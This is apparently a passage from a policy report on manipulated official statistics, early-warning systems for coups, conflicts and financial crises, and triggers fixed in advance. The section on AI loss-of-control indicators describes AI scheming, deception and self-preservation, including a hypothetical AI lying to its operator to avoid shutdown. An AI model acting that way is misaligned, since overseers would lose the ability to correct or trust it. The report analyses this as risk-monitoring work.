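A benefits office that can no longer pay anyone without its AI system has good reason not to disclose this, yet the office itself would report how long a manual restart takes. Police would likewise report how many officers an operation needs. Ordinary measurement errors fall in both directions and partly cancel out. When people who benefit from options closing control the data, the errors tend to fall in the same direction. These errors may also grow as those people gain more control over the statistics office, so an indicator can be least reliable when it matters most.

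### Four ways to spoil a figure

Suppose an office has only 12 people who can assess a claim by hand, and its director wants to hide this. He can report 40, count anyone who did the job ten years ago as trained, stop publishing staff numbers, or dismiss the statistician who reports 12.

Inventing a figure is risky for an office because the figure has to agree with everything else it publishes, such as its payroll. Changing a definition is safer because every number is still accurate under the new one. In 1982 Britain began counting people who claimed unemployment benefits instead of people who had registered for work, which lowered the total by nearly 200,000. The new count was also cheaper to produce, so a convenient definition isn't always dishonest.

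A government can hide a statistic without falsifying it by no longer publishing it. In August 2023 China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. It resumed in January 2024 with a rate of 14.9% that excluded students. Intimidating statisticians can affect every later figure. The Soviet census of 1937 found millions fewer people than Stalin expected, so the authorities suppressed it and executed the officials in charge. The next census, in 1939, reported a total that was acceptable to him.

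### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Figures can also become misleading without anyone lying. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a broader law: the more a number influences social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor.

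Suppose a regulator requires every benefits office to have 40 trained assessors. If an office has 12 and reports 40, that is fraud, and an auditor who counts the assessors will catch it. If the office instead sends 28 receptionists on a one-day course, it can truthfully report 40 certificates, but it can't pay any more claims by hand than before. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and only a drill would expose the problem. Campbell's law covers both cases, as well as the harm done if the course takes staff away from claimants who need help.

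### Reported growth and night-time lights

The strongest evidence that governments with few checks inflate their figures comes from *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022), which compares reported growth with the night-time light that satellites record. Lights generally increase as an economy grows, and a government can't easily fake them. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The basic equation is

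ln(GDP) = *β* ln(lights) + *γA* + *θA* ln(lights) + country effects + year effects,

where *A* measures how authoritarian a country is. The country effects remove lasting differences, such as a habit of lighting streets brightly, and the year effects remove changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. If *θ* were zero, a given growth in lights would go with the same reported growth under any regime.

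Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy that really grew by 6% a year would report 8.1%, and after ten years its official GDP would be about 22% too high.

Manipulation is a more likely explanation for the gap than a quirk of lighting because of where and when the gap appears. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found a larger gap in years of slow growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries, the gap appeared only after they became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. It also appeared in figures for investment and government spending, which depend on the government's own records, but not in those for exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

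Lights are only a rough measure of GDP, though. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) shows that the relationship between the two varies with the size of the area, the period and the satellite. In the United States, lights have been dimming while GDP grows. The satellites also pass over in the small hours, when most shops and restaurants have closed. Across American counties, a 1% increase in the lit area went with 0.27% more GDP, while a 1% increase in the brightness of lit areas went with only 0.03% more. *Place-Based Policy from Space* (2026) adds that the older satellites, whose data Martinez used, had no on-board calibration, produced blurred images and couldn't register differences between very bright places.

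Most of these faults make night lights unreliable for measuring a single district or year. They could explain Martinez's result only if they differed between regimes in a way that tracked growth, for instance if autocracies grew mainly through industries that emit little light. He tested for differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity, and his result held.

It is much harder to show that a single country falsified its figures. Martinez's earlier version lowered China's growth from 1992 to 2008 from more than a tripling of GDP to just under two and a half times. But *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) also used night-time lights, mainly to study the slowdown of 2015, and found that China might have been growing faster than it reported.

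### Argentina's price index

Argentina is a clearer case, because outsiders could measure inflation themselves. Annual inflation passed 12% in 2006. In January 2007 the government intervened in the national statistics institute, INDEC, and official inflation soon looked much lower than the price increases people saw in the shops.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, tested Argentina's official inflation figures with software that recorded online supermarket prices daily from October 2007 to March 2011. He combined the prices using official weights and used a similar method for four other countries. In Chile, online inflation averaged 3.00% a year, against 3.19% in the official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Venezuela it was 27.43% against 29.38%, but in Argentina it was 20.14% against 8.38%.

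The study is convincing because a single supermarket's online prices tracked official inflation over several years in the other four countries. The gap in Argentina remained when Cavallo tried a second supermarket there, a set of goods under price controls, and a basket of 45 basic foods matched to the official one.

False price data also distorted other statistics. When recalculated with Cavallo's prices, the share of Argentines in poverty in early 2011 rises from 9.9% to 25.9%. He calculates that annual GDP growth would have been 0.5% instead of 10%. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes that prices across the whole economy rose as fast as supermarket prices, and the goods he tracked made up just under half of the consumer price index.

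Argentina's official inflation figures took years to correct, despite good evidence that they were wrong. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published their own estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, six years after the government intervened in its statistics agency, and a credible official index returned only in 2016, under a new president.

### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

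On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, as ANI's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers* reports. Hours later President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes his claim that the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". In a post two days later, reproduced by Deseret News (2025), he alleged that she had also inflated job numbers before the 2024 election and corrected them by almost a million afterwards.

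He gave no evidence for either claim. The bureau routinely revises its monthly figures, partly because many employers answer its survey late. It published the largest correction of 2024, a preliminary cut of 818,000 jobs, in August, more than two months before the election. The timing could only have embarrassed the party then in power.

Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that there is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau has reported job losses in some months, and on 7 August 2026 it published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded her dismissal. Hours later the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, as her successor. Trump had first chosen E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some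 Republicans objected.

The bureau has still become weaker. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 it cut its sample of consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. The dismissal caused little of this, because some of the cuts came earlier and both parties had underfunded the bureau for years.

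In this case statisticians have come under pressure, but there is no sign so far of false statistics. The administration wants to remove job protections from tens of thousands of officials, and a former commissioner, Erica Groshen, fears that they will include people who produce the statistics. Under this pressure, an economist could decide not to make an unwelcome correction, and outsiders might never find out.

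### When the measurers have a stake

International bodies can distort figures too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank to investigate, found that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes kept China in 78th place instead of letting it fall to 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had helped apply the pressure. She denied it, and the International Monetary Fund, which she led by 2021, kept her in her post after its own review.

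The Bank also found irregularities in the 2020 data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Not all of them helped the country concerned, since Azerbaijan was ranked 34th when it should have been 28th. The Bank ended the report in 2021. The same conflict of interest can arise wherever an assessor needs money or access from those it assesses, as evaluators inside AI companies do.

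### Checking from outside

An outside check compares an official figure with evidence that somebody else controls. For compute, analysts can use satellite images to count the cooling units on a data centre's roof, estimate how much heat these can remove, and so get a ceiling on the electricity the chips can use. If the ceiling is 100 megawatts and each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the building can run about 71,000 of them. An owner who declares 40,000 would need to explain the difference, though the building may be half empty.

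Electricity records could show whether official economic figures are accurate, provided that the government doesn't control those records. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, admitted in 2007 that he preferred other indicators, including electricity use, to official GDP when judging his own province. But in many countries the state owns the grid, so electricity data may be no more independent than GDP.

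Trading partners' records can expose false statistics because every shipment is recorded by two countries. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei showed in 2004 that the gap between Hong Kong's reported exports to China and China's reported imports from Hong Kong was larger for goods with higher taxes, as one would expect from smuggling. Investigators could also compare reported exports of AI servers with the buyer's import figures. The check is weaker when goods pass through a third country, which is common when the buyer is under export controls.

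The same method works best for emigration, since people who leave one country have to arrive in another. In September 2018 Nicolás Maduro said no more than 600,000 Venezuelans had left in two years. The United Nations, using records from the countries that received them, put departures since 2015 at 1.6 million. The extra year can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Counts based on receiving countries' records miss people without papers and can count a person twice if she moves on to another country.

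Online prices can show what it costs to rent chips or use a model, which helps to check claims about how easily a new firm could enter the market. But prices, satellite images of lights and trade records provide almost no information about enforcement, because an army that no longer needs its soldiers' consent may look the same in this data as one that does.

Outsiders learn about enforcement mostly from leaks, which can reveal what officials would not publish but are too irregular to track changes from quarter to quarter. According to Chinese police documents that journalists published in 2019, a computer platform flagged 24,412 people in part of Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training". The Chinese government called the documents fabricated, but outside experts judged them authentic, and satellite images had already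 shown large new detention sites.

AI makes many forgeries easier to produce. People who invent numbers often leave statistical traces. In many genuine datasets, for example, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1, and careless forgers invent too few that do. A language model could help produce thousands of fake records that pass such tests, or a convincing set of fake leaked police files. AI also makes detection easier, because the same models can read every procurement notice a government issues or count cooling units in thousands of images.

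Whether forgers or checkers gain probably depends on the kind of check. Tests of the figures alone will become much less useful, since a forger can run them before publishing. Comparisons with a foreign customs office's records should remain more useful, because a forger would have to alter those records too.

### Figures that stop appearing

Missing data can itself be a warning. Martinez cites research by Hollyer and colleagues, who found that democracies supply more economic data to the World Bank than other countries do. But underfunded statistics offices also leave gaps. Suppose one government in ten has something to hide about a given series. Those governments stop publishing it 40% of the time, and the others stop 5% of the time for lack of money. When the series disappears, the chance that the government is hiding something is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.045), or 47%. If budget cuts raise the 5%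 rate to 20%, the chance falls to 18%. Governments that cut statistical budgets across the board therefore make deliberate gaps easier to hide.

The details can help distinguish deliberate withholding from a funding problem. China suspended one embarrassing series just after it hit a record high, then brought it back under a definition that lowered it. The American gaps were spread across consumer, producer and import prices as well as unemployment, and the shutdown had a known start and end. Budget cuts tend to fall on expensive surveys, so it is suspicious when an office stops publishing a figure that it still collects for its own use. Outsiders can test a claim that money is short by offering to pay for the series or asking for the raw data. A government that refuses both probably has another reason, though it may be a legitimate one such as privacy.

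### Making false figures harder to sustain

Using several sources helps only if different people control them, because a ministry that supplies all of them can corrupt them all. To measure compute, a reasonable set would be the owner's declaration, a foreign supplier's sales records and commercial satellite images.

Outsiders also need copies of past releases, stored where the publisher can't change or delete them. Without these copies, they can't tell when a publisher has secretly replaced a figure instead of revising it openly and leaving the old one on record. In February 2025, a Harvard law library group released copies of more than 311,000 datasets from the US government's data portal, after officials had begun removing material from federal websites.

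Publishing the method lets other people continue a series if the official version becomes unreliable. Inflación Verdadera, the website that carried Cavallo's Argentine indexes, applied INDEC's pre-2007 methods to online prices. But some details, such as which shops are sampled, have to stay secret. Anyone who knows the sample can hold down prices in those shops alone, which makes the index wrong even if every statistician is honest. A chart in Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021) marks an earlier stage of the Argentine case, when the government tried to find out which shops the statisticians were sampling.

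## How well earlier warning systems have worked

Warnings can be wrong even when the statistics behind them are accurate. Researchers have tried for decades to forecast coups, wars and financial crises, mostly from unfalsified data, and many of their models have produced far more false alarms than true ones, mainly because these events are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a coup occurs in 1% of country-years (one country observed for one year), and a model is right 80% of the time, both when a coup is coming and when it isn't. In 10,000 country-years there are 100 coups, and the model raises an alarm for 80 of them. It also raises an alarm in 20% of the 9,900 country-years without a coup, which adds 1,980 false alarms. So only 80 of its 2,060 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

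A false alarm is an alarm with no event after it, and a missed event is an event with no alarm before it. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends judging forecasts of rare events by their recall, the share of events the model predicted (80% here), and their precision, the share of alarms followed by an event (4% here). Overall accuracy is nearly useless for this. Fewer than 1,000 of the more than one million possible wars between pairs of countries since 1816 happened, so a model that always predicted peace would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

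The model in the example would have to classify 99.2% of the country-years without a coup correctly for half its alarms to be true. But a precision of 4% can be good enough if responding does little harm. Someone who responds to every alarm responds 25 times to prevent one loss, so responding is worthwhile only if each response does less than a twenty-fifth as much harm as that loss. Such alarms might justify an extra inspection, but probably not a ban.

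A model can also look better than it is because it fits chance features of the cases used to build it. Researchers therefore test it out of sample, meaning on other cases, preferably later ones.

### Four variables and a two-year horizon

American intelligence agencies long relied on experts to judge which countries were at risk of upheaval. According to USIP, a peace institute founded by Congress, the experts' failure to predict major events led to a search for statistical models. The best known came from the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funded.

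Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars, genocides, state collapses and sharp turns towards authoritarian rule. New episodes began in 1.9% of country-years. For each of the 117 episodes with usable data, the researchers chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and compared what conditions had been like in all four countries two years before the episode began.

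The model used only four of the many variables tested: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy split between hostile, uncompromising factions, where the odds of instability were about 37 times those in a full autocracy. The model correctly classified 80% of the unstable cases and 82% of the stable ones. Neural networks, a more flexible method, did not do substantially better.

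In a test covering 1995 to 2004, the researchers flagged the riskiest fifth of countries. This identified 18 of 21 new episodes of instability, but 233 of the 251 flags were false alarms. The flags were still informative, because instability began in 7% of the flagged country-years and only 0.3% of the others. Some of the false alarms may have been early, since the researchers estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years.

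The test was not fully out of sample. The researchers re-estimated the weights using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables knowing what had happened in the test years. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) that the model's predictive power had peaked in those years and was relatively poor afterwards. They found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, and the model had rated full autocracies about as safe as full democracies. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

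### Coups and battle deaths

Results from models that forecast only coups come close to the arithmetic above. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* describes a machine-learning model by Andreas Beger and Michael Ward, which they tested on data from 2010 to 2019, when coup attempts occurred in 1.2% of country-years. Given one country-year with an attempt and one without, the model had an 81% chance of ranking the first as riskier. But its average precision across all possible alarm thresholds was only about 5%, compared with 1.2% for random guessing.

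Whether a coup forecast counts as a success can depend on how many countries a government can watch. Forecasts for the year before Turkey's attempted coup in July 2016 did not put the country at especially high risk. A later reconstruction of the 2016 forecast, in Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*, ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for any coup attempt. A government watching the riskiest fifth of countries would have included Turkey, but one with only enough analysts for ten countries would not have.

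Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, report much better results from a machine-learning model at the International Monetary Fund. They trained it on data up to 2019 and used it to predict coups for 2020 to 2022. Nine of the ten countries that had coups were among the 25 it rated riskiest, which implies a precision of 36%. Part of the improvement comes from counting three years together during a surge of coups. The ranking also benefits from hindsight, because it averages the forecasts for all three years and recent coups are an important predictor. A coup in 2020 could therefore raise a country's forecasts for later years, and with them its rank.

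The IMF researchers did not publish the names of high-risk countries that had avoided a coup, citing the sensitivity of such predictions. A public warning could frighten investors or encourage plotters, but withholding the names prevents outsiders from checking the false alarms. Forecasting projects can also lapse. CoupCast, which had published monthly updates, changed hands in December 2021, during the same surge, and its new team was later preparing to relaunch it in spring 2025.

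The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in armed conflict, sometimes for individual squares on a map. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines its forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. The forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. This is a single example, chosen by researchers promoting a rival model, so it doesn't establish how VIEWS performs overall.

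*The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2019) used two decades of unusually detailed data from Colombia and Indonesia and hundreds of risk factors. Its machine-learning models reliably identified places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Mueller and Rauh tried to improve predictions for previously peaceful countries by analysing more than four million newspaper articles. They call this the hard problem because conflict so rarely breaks out in such countries.

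*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked 13 teams to forecast a range of possible death tolls and the probability of each. The single best guess for a peaceful district may be zero deaths even if there is a small chance of a massacre. A forecast that gives a 3% chance of 500 deaths is more useful to someone deciding whether to send observers, though it takes many such forecasts to find out whether 3% was right.

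### Currency and banking crises

Economists had more events to work with. Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart studied 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995, and published their "signals approach" in 1998. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, and the signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months. They chose each threshold to minimise the noise-to-signal ratio,

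share of quiet months with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis months with a signal.

Their best indicator was an unusually strong real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are compared with those of other countries. It gave a signal in 25% of the months within two years before a crisis and in 5% of other months. A crisis followed about two-thirds of its signals. That is far better than the coup models, but mainly because about 28% of all months were within two years before a crisis. If only 1% had been, a crisis would have followed about 5% of the signals.

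Those results came from the data used to set the thresholds. Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo then asked how useful three published models would have been in late 1996, before the Asian financial crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third, the signals approach, was somewhat informative but unreliable.

The credit-to-GDP gap, developed at the Bank for International Settlements, is a widely used warning indicator for banking crises. If households and firms owe 150% of GDP and the long-run trend is 135%, the gap is 15 points, which suggests that lending has grown faster than the economy can support. But analysts have to estimate the trend without later data. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found that revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because later data changed the estimated trend. The gap can also miss dangers from abroad. Germany had no domestic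 credit boom before 2008, yet several of its banks needed rescuing, partly because they had bought American mortgage investments.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested the indicators against the 2008 financial crisis by comparing 107 countries on more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. They found no link between most of the commonly cited causes and how badly countries suffered. They pointed out that early warning is even harder, since it also requires predicting when a crisis will come. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos, who used a somewhat longer crisis period, were less pessimistic. They found that low foreign reserves and an overvalued currency, two of the strongest indicators in earlier research, had again identified vulnerable countries.

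Studies disagree on whether machine learning predicts financial crises better than logistic regression. Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz compared several methods on 45 years of banking crises in rich countries. The machine-learning models fitted past data very closely but did worse than logistic regression when predicting later crises. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues, using data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, found that most of the machine-learning models did better. The longer record may explain some of the difference, since flexible models need many examples to avoid learning chance patterns.

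### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Another approach needs no record of past collapses. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, where a small push can cause a large and lasting change. If *x* is a system's distance from its normal state and *r* is its recovery rate, then

d*x*/d*t* = −*rx*,

and a fraction e^(−*r*) of the disturbance remains after one period. At a recovery rate of 1, 0.37 of it remains. At a rate of 0.1, 0.90 does.

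If random shocks keep arriving, the same fraction, e^(−*r*), is also the correlation between one reading and the next, called autocorrelation. A system that recovers slowly stays close to its last reading because it has recovered little in between. Its fluctuations also grow as *r* falls, since their variance is proportional to 1/*r* when the shocks stay the same. Rising autocorrelation and variance could therefore warn of a tipping point before the system collapses.

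Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested warning statistics in a small American lake by gradually adding predatory fish until they dominated the food web. The statistics rose more than a year before the change was complete, but did not rise in a nearby lake that the researchers left alone.

Evidence from history is weaker because researchers tend to examine only systems that collapsed. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems whose recovery rate never changed and picked out the runs that collapsed by chance. These runs showed the supposed warning signs unusually often, because a system that drifts a long way in one direction before collapsing looks like one that is recovering slowly. An analyst who studied only those runs would conclude that the method worked, although recovery had never slowed. Experiments like the one in the lake avoid this bias.

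Some changes give no such signal. A large shock can push a healthy system into a different state, and a rapid change in conditions may leave no time to measure anything. A leader may cancel an election without the country first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. Detecting the signal also takes many readings. With 20 annual readings before a change and 20 after, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 would be smaller than the typical error in the comparison. Most measures of democracy come out once a year, so they are poorly suited to this method.

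Measuring recovery time could be more useful for organisations that rely on AI, because they have frequent small disturbances. If a tax office's backlog takes one day to clear after a brief AI outage this year and four days after a similar outage next year, the office is recovering more slowly. That would be worth investigating even if nobody knew where the tipping point was.

### Watching for signs of an attack

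Intelligence agencies often have to warn about events with few or no precedents. In the indications-and-warning method, analysts list in advance what an opponent would probably do before attacking, such as calling up reserves or moving blood supplies to the front. Each item is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication. Writing the list beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome sign.

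A good indicator has to be rare in quiet periods as well as common before attacks. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1%, and troop movements precede 90% of attacks but also occur in 30% of quiet periods because of exercises. Seeing troop movements raises the chance of an attack only to 3%. If medical supplies also move before 90% of attacks, but in only 1% of quiet periods, seeing them move raises the chance from 1% to 48%.

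Lists can also make analysts see threats that aren't there. In 1981 the Soviet Union began Operation RYAN, in which intelligence officers abroad looked for preparations for a nuclear attack, including lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow had asked for alarming reports, so his colleagues sent them without believing them.

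The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has applied the method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that its designers didn't intend, and gradual drift in the system's behaviour. The framework has five warning levels above normal operation, which is level 0:

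| Level | What observers would find |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
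| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think all seven indicators have already appeared across experiments, research and real use, which would rule out levels 0 and 1. Level 5 describes the disaster itself, so any useful warning has to come from levels 2 to 4, which are hard to tell apart. An AI system that lied to its operator to avoid being shut down, while secretly pursuing another goal, could count as deception, self-preservation and scheming at once. A single case might therefore meet part of the description of level 4 but otherwise belong at level 2.

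The number of incidents depends partly on how much people use AI. If something goes wrong in one session per million, 10 million sessions produce 10 incidents and a billion produce 1,000. The warning level could therefore rise from "isolated" to "widespread" incidents even if the systems had become no more dangerous. Reporting incidents per million sessions would avoid this, but companies would have to disclose how many sessions they run.

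The framework gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, which helps when they have to make quick decisions. But nobody knows how often level 3 would lead to level 5. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. Their indicators cover only AI systems that misbehave, so they would give no warning if a society lost its options to AI systems that did exactly what their operators asked.

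### No earlier AI transition to learn from

Researchers built the statistical models of coups and crises from many past cases. Cebotari and colleagues drew on a database of 491 coups and attempted coups since 1950, and Goldstone and colleagues used 117 episodes of instability. Both could compare these with many country-years without such events. No society has been through an AI transition, so researchers have neither a set of countries that lost the ability to reverse course nor a set that kept it. Without both, they can't calculate the precision or recall of any indicator for the transition as a whole.

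Even a long record helps only if the same causes keep operating. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) warns that machine forecasts work poorly for rare events without enough historical data, and for situations that have changed in ways the data don't reflect. AI could produce both problems. A coup model trained on cases in which officers had to win over their soldiers may be useless for predicting a coup that uses automated forces.

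Forecasters also need to know when the event has happened so they can tell which indicators work. Coups happen on known dates, so coup forecasters can discard a bad indicator after a few years of poor results. But an arrangement can become irreversible without anyone noticing until someone tries to undo it and fails. A warning about lock-in might therefore remain unconfirmed for decades, and people watching an AI transition might never find out which indicators were bad.

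Some parts of the transition have precedents. Researchers can still study how coups fail or how governments lose elections, as long as they check whether AI has changed the conditions. Smaller reversals could also provide new evidence. If 1,000 public bodies reported on their AI systems and 2% tried to withdraw one each year, there would be about 100 attempts after five years, nearly as many cases as Goldstone and colleagues had. Researchers could see whether falling staff numbers or a high fallback ratio had preceded the failed attempts, then test those indicators on later attempts.

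However, organisations would mostly attempt withdrawals they expected to succeed, which would make reversal look easier than it is. Drills at randomly chosen organisations would correct for this, but they would still show little about withdrawing a system from a whole country at once, when every office would be competing to hire the few people who remembered how to work without it.

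## Tying indicators to responses fixed in advance

The people who should act on a warning often have reasons to wait, even when the warning is accurate. One remedy is to agree in advance on a trigger, which pairs a threshold with a response that is required when an indicator crosses it. Governments have used triggers for banks, budgets and disasters, with mixed results. More recently, AI companies have written some for themselves.

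### Why people break promises to act later

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can have a good plan and still have good reason to abandon it later. Economists call such plans time-inconsistent. For example, a government that wants no houses on a flood plain can announce that it will never build dams to protect them. But once people have built houses there, the dams are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build despite the announcement.

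Suppose a ministry warns a benefits agency that it will suspend the agency's AI system if the agency lets its manual backup lapse. The backup costs $5 million a year, and a suspension would cost the agency $40 million. The agency will pay for the backup only if it thinks the chance of suspension is above 5/40, or 12.5%. But once the backup is gone, suspending the system would stop people's payments without bringing back the staff. The agency knows that the ministry would therefore probably relent.

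Uncertain measurements make it easier to back down from a planned response. If an indicator reads 21 against a limit of 20, with a margin of error of 3, someone will doubt the number and suggest waiting for another reading, without having to argue against the rule. Agreeing on the response beforehand helps because people choose it before they know whom it will burden, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to do so openly.

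### The seven parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has seven parts. The American rule for the most weakly capitalised banks, which Congress passed in 1991, has them all:

| Part | Question it settles | American bank rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What to watch | Tangible equity as a share of assets |
| Threshold | When to act | 2% or less |
| Certifier | Who decides that the bank has crossed it | The bank's federal regulator |
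| Response | What has to happen | Receivership or conservatorship, unless the regulator documents a better option |
| Deadline | How soon | 90 days |
| Release condition | When the restrictions end | The bank rebuilds its capital |
| Penalty for inaction | What happens if the responder fails to act | A public investigation if the failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund |

The last two parts are easy to forget, but they matter because officials hesitate to start something they don't know how to stop, and responders usually wait if delay has no consequences for them.

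### Banks and budgets

Congress wrote the bank rule, known as prompt corrective action, because regulators in the 1980s had let insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined how the rule had worked in the financial crisis. It found that every bank that had gone through the process for low capital since 2008 and then failed had caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process.

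The main fault was in the measure, because a bank's capital falls only after the bank has recognised its losses. Examiners had often noticed risky lending or bad management much earlier, and the audit office recommended adding an earlier indicator. The problem hasn't gone away. Silicon Valley Bank counted as "well capitalised" at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. When a trigger is tied to a lagging indicator, regulators can follow the rule and still act too late.

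The countercyclical capital buffer, part of an international agreement of 2010, uses an earlier measure but leaves more to judgement. Regulators can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, then release it in a crisis. The agreement's guide is the credit-to-GDP gap. For a gap *g* between 2 and 10 points, the suggested buffer, as a percentage of banks' risk-weighted assets, is

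2.5 × (*g* − 2)/8,

which gives 1.25% for a gap of 6. Regulators don't have to follow the guide, and few countries had built up a buffer before the pandemic. Britain had, and cut it from 1% to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. Several countries now hold a buffer even in normal times, which makes them less dependent on an early warning.

The European Union's deficit rules had a clear measure and threshold, but the finance ministers who decided on enforcement had a stake in the outcome. Governments were supposed to keep deficits within 3% of GDP or face escalating demands and eventually fines. By 2003 France and Germany had both broken the limit. The European Commission recommended the next step, but that November the ministers suspended the procedure. Each of the two countries could vote in the other's case. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension in 2004, but it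 couldn't make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations.

In 2011 the EU reversed the default for many sanctions, so that the Commission's proposal takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it. Five years later Spain and Portugal became liable for fines, and the Commission proposed fines of zero. Governments could no longer easily block a penalty, but the Commission was lenient instead.

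### Famine warnings and automatic aid

Forecasters began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in the second half of 2010 and issued dozens of bulletins over the following months. Large-scale aid arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Researchers later estimated that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012. The delay was partly due to the armed group al-Shabaab, which had expelled aid agencies, and to American anti-terrorism laws that made donors wary of working in its territory. But nothing obliged donors to respond to a forecast, and many waited for the declaration.

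A famine declaration is a very late signal. One of its criteria is a death rate above 2 per 10,000 people a day. In a population of a million, that means 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 in the month it might take to deliver food.

In forecast-based aid, donors set aside money and agree in advance which forecast will release it, so they don't have to decide during the crisis. In July 2020 a flood forecast in Bangladesh triggered a United Nations scheme, and about 23,000 households received roughly $53 each before the water peaked. In a non-randomized comparison with similar households that had missed out, Ashley Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood and were still eating somewhat better three months later. In Mongolia, researchers found that help given before a harsh winter reduced herders' losses of some kinds of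 livestock. Few evaluations compare early aid with the same aid given later, so there is little evidence of how much the timing contributes.

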